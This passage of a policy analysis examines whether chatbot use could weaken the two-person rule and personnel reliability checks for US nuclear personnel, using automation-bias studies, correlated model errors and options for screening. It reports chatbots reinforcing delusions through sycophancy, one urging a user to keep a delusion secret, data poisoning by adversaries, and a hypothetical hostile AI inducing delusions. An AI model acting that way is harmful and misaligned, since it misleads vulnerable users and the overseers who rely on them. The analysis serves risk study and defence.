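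In a more plausible version, one partner is deluded and the other is impressionable. The deluded partner could share pages of chatbot replies that agree with the belief, which might look like outside confirmation. A junior partner who trusted the same chatbot could find these replies harder to dismiss than the bare claim. This is speculation, since nobody has tested it.

### Could both partners get the same wrong answer?

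The evidence on this question is better, and some of it predates chatbots. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flight tasks. An automated aid sometimes failed to report a problem or gave an instruction that other instruments contradicted. The crews were as likely as the solo participants to miss the problem or follow the bad instruction.

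Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) repeated the test with professional pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, and adding a second pilot again did not remove the bias. Neither training about the bias nor on-screen reminders to verify the information helped. After a false warning of an engine fire, some crews remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

These experiments closely resemble two operators using the same chatbot. Pilots also train to cross-check each other, so a lack of discipline probably doesn't explain the result. The main difference is that a cockpit aid is an official instrument that the crew has good reason to trust. Operators might be more skeptical of a chatbot, or they might be less skeptical because it can explain a wrong answer fluently.

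In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested how strongly wrong advice affects experts. They asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Chance that two would both be wrong after a wrong suggestion |
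|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 64% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 30% |

The last column is calculated, since the radiologists worked alone. It assumes that two radiologists see the same suggestion and otherwise err independently. After a right suggestion, two very experienced radiologists would both be wrong only 3 percent of the time. A wrong suggestion makes it about ten times as likely that both are wrong, even though they never speak to each other.

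Two people using the same chatbot do not always get the same answer, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and respond to how each person phrases the question. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers 10 percent of the time. If the errors are random, two people who ask separately will both get a wrong answer 1 percent of the time. If instead the chatbot has learned something false about one topic in ten and repeats it whenever asked, both will get a wrong answer 10 percent of the time. Repeated errors should worry operators most, because asking again does not reveal them.

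Using different chatbots would reduce this problem, but probably by less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 350 models. On one set of test questions with four options each, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies. As chatbots improve, they should make fewer mistakes but may have a larger share of them in common.

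Chatbots also give similar answers to open-ended questions. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the replies compared time to either a river or a weaver. Similar metaphors are harmless, but an operator who asks what might explain an odd noise could benefit from an unusual suggestion. If both partners receive the same short list of likely causes, neither may think of anything else.

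An adversary could also deliberately cause both people to get the same wrong answer. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, they raise the possibility of data poisoning, in which someone plants false material for a model to learn from. They also warn that keeping a human in charge of nuclear decisions may be "necessary but insufficient" if technology makes the human's information unreliable. Adding a second person does not solve this if both rely on the same source.

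### Could a chatbot talk a worried partner out of speaking up?

Suppose a technician thinks a colleague has skipped a step or started talking strangely. The technician is not sure whether it is serious and describes the situation to a chatbot that evening. The chatbot replies that the colleague is probably just tired, and the technician lets the matter drop.

Chatbots can change people's minds. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Three rounds of conversation reduced their confidence in the theory by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The study used the chatbot to persuade people of the truth. A chatbot might influence a technician who only wants advice much less, but a confident, detailed reply might also persuade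 the technician to drop a well-founded worry.

Chatbots can also affect opinions without arguing openly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to suggest text that favored one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned toward that side. Two partners who used the same assistant to draft an incident report could therefore drift in the same direction. But many people have no firm view on whether social media is good for society, whereas operators have trained opinions about their procedures.

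Sycophancy makes a chatbot's effect on these checks harder to predict. A sycophantic chatbot would normally support a technician who said that a colleague was behaving dangerously. But if the technician asked, "I'm overreacting, aren't I?", the chatbot would do harm by agreeing, and someone reluctant to report a friend is likely to ask in just that way. Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), an opinion article by the retired Army pilot Crispin Burke, points out that a chatbot hears only one side of a dispute and that users control what it learns. The account would be even less complete if the dispute involved classified details, which the technician should not type into a commercial chatbot.

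No experiment seems to have tested whether chatbots make people less likely to report a colleague. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by giving trained volunteers a realistic story about a partner's behavior, letting some of them discuss it with a chatbot, and comparing how many would report it. Some stories would need to describe behavior that didn't warrant a report, because otherwise a chatbot that encouraged people to report everything would look good. For now, it is plausible that chatbots discourage reporting, but there is less evidence for this than for two people receiving the same wrong answer.

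### How much difference a shared cause makes

Engineers use a simple formula to estimate how often one cause will disable both a machine and its backup. For two people it is:

P(both) = βp + ((1−β)p)²

Here *p* is the chance that one person's judgment is compromised, and β (beta) is the share of that chance due to a cause that affects both people together. The first term, βp, covers cases in which both fail from the shared cause, and the second covers cases in which each fails separately for other reasons.

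Assume that *p* is 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. The table shows what happens as β rises.

| β | Pairs per million in which both are compromised | How many times rarer than one person being compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 201 | 5 |

If β is 0.05, both partners are compromised about 51 times as often as they would be if their failures were independent. Almost all of this comes from the first term. A small shared cause can matter far more than many separate ones, and screening each person further for separate problems would barely change how often both are compromised. But the pair is still compromised only about one-twentieth as often as one person alone, so the rule is still well worth having.

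The figure of 51 depends heavily on the assumed value of *p*. If one person in 100 were compromised instead of one in 1,000, the same β would make joint failure only about six times as likely as under independence. Joint failures would be more common, but a larger share of them would happen because two people were compromised independently.

Nobody has measured β for chatbots, and 0.05 is only an assumption. Engineers can estimate β for machinery from records of past breakdowns, but no such records exist for pairs of operators who use chatbots. Applying the formula loosely to the simulation with nurses gives a β of about 0.6, which shows that β can be high without any AI. But that figure is based on missed drug errors rather than compromised judgment, and it includes errors that were hard for anyone to spot. A chatbot's contribution to β might be much smaller.

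β is also not a fixed property of a chatbot. It should be near zero for a pair in which one partner never uses chatbots, and higher for two people who use the same one all day. It would differ between the three kinds of failure as well. Researchers could estimate it for wrong answers by giving pairs of operators a set of simulated faults and comparing pairs who share a chatbot with pairs who use different ones or none.

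The risk that both partners are deluded at once is tiny, even with a shared cause. In the earlier example, one person in 10,000 becomes deluded each year and stays so for three months, so one in 40,000 is deluded at any time. If β is 0.05, both members will be deluded in about one pair in 800,000. A program of 10,000 people has 5,000 pairs if everybody has one regular partner, so it would have such a pair about once in 40 years. The two would still have to agree on the same dangerous act.

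### Which chatbots the US military supplies

How often partners share a chatbot depends partly on the Pentagon, which now provides several. It launched its GenAI.mil platform on December 9, 2025, starting with a government version of Google's Gemini, according to the Chief Digital and AI Office's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in an email, quoted by Joint Base San Antonio, that the platform was available from the first day on the desktops of all military personnel, civilian employees and contractors.

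At the end of August 2026, the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government to its AI system options. In the official news article *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Lopez describes this as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion." Kim and colleagues' results suggest that those opinions would be less independent than they sound.

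The number of GenAI.mil users has grown quickly. *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* (Department of War) reported more than one million unique users after two months, and the Chief Digital and AI Office (2026) reported more than 1.6 million in June. By the end of August the department counted 1.7 million in a workforce of 3 million, according to Fortune (2026). This count is safer to use than the conflicting figure of more than 2 million users in a week.

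By the lower figure, about 57 percent of the workforce has used GenAI.mil at least once. If partners were random members of the workforce, both would have used it in about a third of pairs, and both would be among the half million who use it nearly every day in about 3 percent. These estimates are a weak guide to nuclear crews, because the department has not published figures for people in the PRP. Members of the same unit probably have similar habits, which would make shared use more common than the estimates suggest.

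When the platform launched, Hegseth wrote that "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day" and that "it should be your teammate." The official announcements mostly describe office work, such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. The platform handles sensitive but unclassified information.

That limit is temporary. A senior official told Harper that the Pentagon would also put the most advanced commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks. Some models were already doing classified work. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was preparing to move all such work off Anthropic's models by October.

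Personal use adds to this and is harder to count. Burke quotes Major General Hank Taylor, then the top US Army officer in Korea, as saying "Chat and I are really close lately." He had spoken of using a chatbot for personal decisions and encouraged subordinates to do the same. If a commander recommends a particular chatbot, everyone in the unit may end up getting advice from it.

### Why the two-person rule may hold anyway

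The two-person rule exists mainly to stop one person from acting alone, so the partners do not need independent opinions about everything. A deluded technician who wants to open a weapon needs a partner who will help or at least look away. Even a partner who has received the same poor advice about a maintenance problem would object to opening the weapon, because it is plainly forbidden.

Fixed procedures also give the pair information that does not come from a chatbot. A missile crew verifies a launch order with codes, and a maintenance team works through a written checklist. If one partner reads a step and the other confirms it against the equipment, an earlier conversation with ChatGPT is unlikely to affect the check. This protection lasts only as long as people consult the checklist itself. It would disappear if a unit started asking a chatbot to summarize the procedures, because any error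 in the summary would reach both partners and look official.

Operators may also have no access to a chatbot while they work. The military generally bars personal phones from areas that hold its most sensitive material, and GenAI.mil's move to classified networks does not mean it will reach a launch control center or a weapons storage area. A partner who notices a problem there would have to deal with it immediately, without consulting a chatbot.

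These points are convincing for turning a key or handling a weapon, but much less so for decisions that call for judgment. No checklist fully covers whether an unfamiliar reading is dangerous, whether an unclear rule permits a shortcut, or whether a partner has been acting strangely for the past few weeks. People have time to think about these questions away from the duty station, often at home, where they can use a chatbot.

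## What reliability programs could do about chatbot use

The U.S. government already has rules about AI for people in sensitive jobs, but they mostly protect data. Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned the Chinese model from civilian agencies, citing malware and the transfer of data to servers in China. Such a ban does not help an employee who develops a delusion while using an approved chatbot. Graham's *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is also preparing required AI training, which an official in charge of security education called "very basic."

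John Berry, a lawyer who represents people with security clearances, wrote on ClearanceJobs that in his cases involving intelligence agencies, officials already ask cleared staff about their chatbot use. He does not think that using an AI companion, a chatbot designed for friendship or romance, is disqualifying in itself. But he warns that "excessive reliance" on one could raise doubts about a person's judgment, and that a foreign power could exploit the attachment. This is his reading of the clearance guidelines, not official policy, and he notes that agencies' rules on AI differ and are changing quickly.

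Official advice that does address users' mental health comes from an Army hospital. Colonel Amit Gupta, chief of mental health at Carl R. Darnall Army Medical Center, said in Minnie's *Knowing when to seek real help* (2026) that staff had seen chatbots "strengthening people's paranoia" or encouraging isolation and aggressive or suicidal behavior. Gupta did not say whether any of these patients were soldiers, and Army hospitals also treat soldiers' families. He thinks people need help if they get stuck in repetitive conversations or start to struggle at home or work. He also thinks chatbots can do some good, such as encouraging people to see a doctor.

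### RAND's judgment and advice

In a 2025 RAND report, Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer consider three ways chatbot-linked delusions could threaten national security. A chatbot might reinforce a delusion without anyone intending it, which they call "epistemic drift." An adversary might use chatbots to cause delusions on purpose, or a future AI with much broader abilities and harmful goals might do so itself.

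RAND expects drift to affect few people and does not expect them to be concentrated in positions that matter for national security. It is more worried about an adversary or a hostile AI choosing its targets. HSToday describes how an adversary might target a single intelligence officer by isolating the officer, filling their social media feed with conspiracy theories and drawing them into increasingly addictive use of AI. RAND found practical, psychological, commercial and strategic obstacles to all three scenarios.

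An adversary would choose someone for their access, so rates of delusion in the general public would be a poor guide to an operator's risk of being targeted. Screeners would learn more by asking who runs the chatbot, or whether a new online acquaintance recommended it, than by asking about hours of use, which would not reveal an attack.

RAND recommends that doctors ask patients about recent or heavy chatbot use, partly to find out how common the problem is. It also recommends training high-value groups in digital literacy and "cognitive resilience", including through military readiness programs, and having agencies rehearse their response to a deliberate attack. None of its seven recommendations calls for removing heavy users from sensitive posts.

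Resilience training is less promising than it sounds. Training about automation bias did not help the pilots in Mosier and Skitka's experiment, and the patient who worked in medicine became delusional even though she understood language models. Operators may find it easier to learn to recognize a delusion in a colleague than to resist one of their own.

### How clinicians suggest asking

Shaddy Saba and William Weeks recommended in *JAMA Psychiatry* that therapists ask about AI as routinely as they ask about sleep or alcohol. According to Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?'* (2026), Saba suggests that therapists mention that many people now use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, then ask whether the patient has tried it. They can then ask what helped and what caused problems. Saba warns that patients who feel judged will not want to work with the therapist.

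The psychiatrist John Torous goes into more detail. Torous, in *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, lists five subjects to cover:

- how often, how long and at what times the person uses a chatbot
- what they talk about, and whether they keep returning to the same topics
- what they get from it and how they feel afterward
- whether it is replacing something that used to help
- which chatbot it is, and whether they would share a transcript

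His team sent more than 100 clinicians a description of a patient who had quit a support group and was spending several hours a night with a chatbot. Most responded with curiosity, but many did not ask basic questions about how much the patient used it and when. Clinicians in a reliability program would probably need training too.

The American Psychological Association's 2026 guide tells patients to limit their AI use so that it does not crowd out sleep, work or other people, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). An operator could follow this advice without any official knowing how many hours they spent using chatbots. Kumari and Otermans (2026), in *Chatbot psychosis*, argue that restricting chatbots is unlikely to be effective or proportionate when so many people use them.

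This advice is meant for clinicians whose patients want help. A PRP member's clinician can also affect their job, so the member may give an answer that protects it, however kindly the clinician asks.

### What privacy rules protect

Most service members have more privacy than PRP members when they seek mental health care. The Department of Defense's *Command Notification Requirements to Dispel Stigmas in Providing Mental Health Care* (2023) generally keeps voluntary care confidential, while allowing for commanders' need to know. The aim is for people to seek care "without fear of command notification or professional penalty," according to the Military Health System's *Department of Defense Works to Dispel Stigma of Seeking Mental Health Care* (2023). But older Department of Defense wording listed PRP membership as a reason for clinicians to notify a commander. Under the PRP manual, clinicians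 also tell the certifying official about findings that might bear on a member's fitness.

Security clearance rules bar officials from holding mental health counseling against someone when there is no other reason for concern, according to Jones in *Security Clearance Psychological Evaluations*. Officials can still act on worrying behavior without a diagnosis, and someone who refuses an official evaluation without good cause will normally lose the case. Officials therefore do not need a rule about chatbots to have somebody examined. In a Department of Energy clearance case (2026), a person's paranoia and conflicts at work raised concerns, and nobody had to know the cause before arranging an evaluation. A psychologist who met the person twice then diagnosed a psychotic disorder caused by a substance.

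Chat logs are harder to obtain because they are not among the records PRP members agree to share. The Pentagon could ask members to share them too. Without consent, officials would generally need a warrant or other legal process to get private conversations from a chatbot company.

### Comparing the options

| Option | What it would catch | Whom it would wrongly burden | How members could evade it | Effect on candor and privacy |
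|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the rules as they are | Delusions that show at work and that somebody reports | Few people | Keep quiet at work | No change |
| Disqualify people above a set amount of use | Some heavy users who are becoming ill | Many healthy heavy users | Understate their use | A strong reason to lie |
| Ask a neutral question in the health interview | Some people who are distressed or want to talk | Few, if the answer alone has no consequences | Give a bland answer | Depends on who learns the answer |
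| Teach peers and supervisors the warning signs | Strange claims and sudden changes | Eccentric or tired colleagues | Hide the belief at work | Members may say less to each other |
| Offer care that does not automatically end certification | People who know something is wrong | Almost nobody | Stay away | More candor with clinicians, but officials may learn less |
| Have partners form their own views first, or use different sources | Shared wrong answers | Everyone, slightly | Ask the chatbot first and not mention it | Little effect |
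| Monitor chat logs | Delusions that members describe to a monitored chatbot | People with unusual or very private conversations | Use a personal account | A large loss of both |

**Leaving the rules alone** has some merit, because a certifying official can already suspend a deluded officer on the day a report arrives. But the report may never arrive. Officials would also have no common approach to reports involving a chatbot, so one might dismiss a report about ChatGPT while another suspended everyone who used it. The Pentagon could reduce this inconsistency with a short note explaining that chatbot use is not adverse information in itself, but that a bizarre belief is a concern wherever it came from.

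**A limit on use** would be simple to apply, but it would conflict with other Pentagon policy. In an email quoted by Joint Base San Antonio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to log in to GenAI.mil and use AI daily. Officials disagree about how many people do. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June 2026 that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, according to DefenseScoop (2026), but Harper reported an estimate of about half a million later that year. The Pentagon could limit only private use, but it could not easily monitor that use. A limit would also flag thousands of healthy people for each case. It would be inconsistent with how the PRP treats alcohol, since the program does not count drinks when it judges someone's drinking.

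**A neutral question** would work best if it asked about more than hours of use. Some people with delusions are proud of what they think they have discovered, and might describe it readily if a clinician asked what they talked to the chatbot about. Others would keep it secret, as ChatGPT urged the Danish student to do. The PRP would also have to introduce a regular interview to ask the question. A program that mainly needed RAND's kind of data could ask anonymously, which would make it easier to answer honestly but would not identify anyone who needed help.

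**Training peers and supervisors** would address the silence that let Jelly stay on guard duty at Bangor. The training should focus on signs that are rare among healthy people, such as a belief that a chatbot has given the person a mission. The American Psychiatric Association's *Psych News Special Report* describes warning signs in thought, mood, behavior and sleep, and recommends making the person safe, arranging a clinical assessment and pausing harmful use of AI. Colleagues will sometimes be wrong, and a few may report a rival out of malice, so a supervisor should check what the reported person said before acting.

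The program could also invite families to call for advice, since they are often the first to notice a problem. Some would hesitate because the household depends on the member's pay.

**Protected care** could reach people before they have a delusion, when they are just sleeping badly or feeling anxious. Michigan Medicine says that people who get specialized care soon after psychotic symptoms begin tend to do better over the long term. Under the Brandon Act, service members can already start a confidential referral for a mental health evaluation through a commander or supervisor (Military Health System, 2026), but a worried PRP member might not want to approach someone at work.

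Care cannot be completely confidential if a patient who believes the enemy is sending them messages is due on shift that night. As a compromise, the clinician could tell the certifying official that the member is temporarily unfit, and give the details only if the official needs them to decide about certification. The PRP already allows suspensions of up to a year without decertification, so treatment does not have to end someone's career. This compromise would not help people who see no reason to seek care.

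As an extra precaution, members who have recovered could write down their early warning signs and give a chatbot permission to intervene if it detects them again. Morrin and colleagues suggest this approach, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). A program should not rely on it to decide that someone is fit for duty, because chatbots respond unevenly to delusions.

**Recording separate views** would protect the two-person rule from shared errors, but would not detect illness. Before asking a chatbot about a strange reading, each partner would write down what they thought had caused it. They would then check the chatbot's answer against the equipment and the technical manual. This would take a few minutes, which an emergency might not allow.

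Using two different chatbots would be weaker protection, since models share many errors. HSToday reports that Swedish researchers invented a disease called "Bixonimania," which several AI programs then described as if it were real. It also warns, citing RAND, that an adversary who controlled 0.1 percent of a model's training data might make the model give false information.

**Monitoring chat logs** would provide the most detail about what a member believes. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) examined related systems that monitor workers' behavior at nuclear sites. They warn that such systems may flag cultural differences or neurodivergent behavior (such as that of some autistic people) as suspicious. Managers could also use them to harass someone, or gradually extend them to unapproved purposes. Human observers who know a person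 may notice things the system can't detect.

Even a very accurate monitor would raise many false alarms. Suppose it flagged 99 percent of deluded members and only 1 percent of healthy ones in a year. If one member in 10,000 were deluded, it would flag about 100 healthy people to find that one. If it checked everyone monthly and made new errors each time, it would flag more than 1,100 healthy people over the year. Nobody has shown that a monitor can be this accurate, and Baweja and colleagues note that there are very few known insider cases to test one on.

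The Pentagon could monitor its own platform more easily than personal phones, where members would probably have their most revealing conversations. Monitoring might also take away an outlet from members who use a chatbot because they fear seeing a doctor. Programs could make better use of chat logs by asking for them during a clinical evaluation that had begun for another reason. Psychiatrists understood the Danish student's illness much better once they had read his conversations, but he had shared them voluntarily, and a PRP member might feel unable to refuse.

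### A missile officer who sees a hidden pattern

Suppose a missile officer talks to a chatbot for three hours a night and sleeps badly. One morning she tells a colleague that the chatbot has revealed a hidden pattern in the alerts on the crew's equipment.

She may have found a real fault that the maintenance team missed, or she may be exaggerating the importance of a coincidence. She may be like the people described in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), who become preoccupied with ideas they developed with a chatbot, often with a sense of discovery, but are not clinically ill. Or she may have a delusion. The colleague cannot tell which from that one sentence, but can ask her what the pattern is and what she thinks it means.

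| Fact | What it should prompt |
|---|---|
| She uses a chatbot for three hours a night | Nothing by itself |
| She sleeps badly | A conversation about fatigue, as with any crew member |
| She says a chatbot found a pattern in the alerts | A report and a conversation before her next shift |
| She gave the chatbot data about the alerts | A security inquiry, whether or not she is well |
| She can explain the pattern and wants someone to test it | A technical check |
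| She thinks the alerts contain messages for her, or won't consider another explanation | Suspension and an urgent clinical evaluation |
| She intends to act on the messages | Immediate removal from duty and emergency help |

A rough calculation shows why the remark matters much more than the hours. At the rates assumed earlier, one member in 40,000 has a chatbot-linked delusion at any time. Heavy use multiplies the odds by about 2.2. If poor sleep is twice as common among deluded people as among other missile officers, it doubles the odds again, to about 1 in 9,000. If half of deluded members would make such a remark during a three-month illness, but only one healthy member in 4,000 would make one in three months, the remark multiplies the odds by 2,000. The chance that she is deluded is then about 18 percent.

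That figure is probably too high. Talking to a chatbot until late at night causes poor sleep, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. Healthy people may also talk about hidden patterns more often than assumed. If they did so ten times as often, the chance would be about 2 percent. That would still justify talking to her before she next went on duty, but not decertifying her.

A limit of two hours of chatbot use a night might have removed her from duty earlier, but it might also have removed a healthy crewmate who practiced Spanish with a chatbot for just as long. She could also have evaded the limit by reporting only one hour. A health interview in January would have revealed little if her intense use began in March. Monitoring GenAI.mil logs would have missed everything she typed into her own phone. With protected care, she might have seen a doctor about her sleep before she mentioned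 a pattern.

If her launch partner pasted her description into the same chatbot and asked whether it made sense, a sycophantic reply might persuade him too. He should instead look at the alert records himself, through an approved system, and ask a maintenance specialist what could have caused the alerts.

If her explanation worried the certifying official, the official should suspend her while a clinician examined her. The clinician would ask about the chatbot, drugs, medication and earlier episodes of unusually high energy. If she turned out to be exhausted, or to have been right about the equipment, the official could lift the suspension. If she had a delusion, treatment would come first, and the official would later decide whether she was well enough to return. Her colleague is more likely to report what she said if he has seen other officers come back from a suspension.
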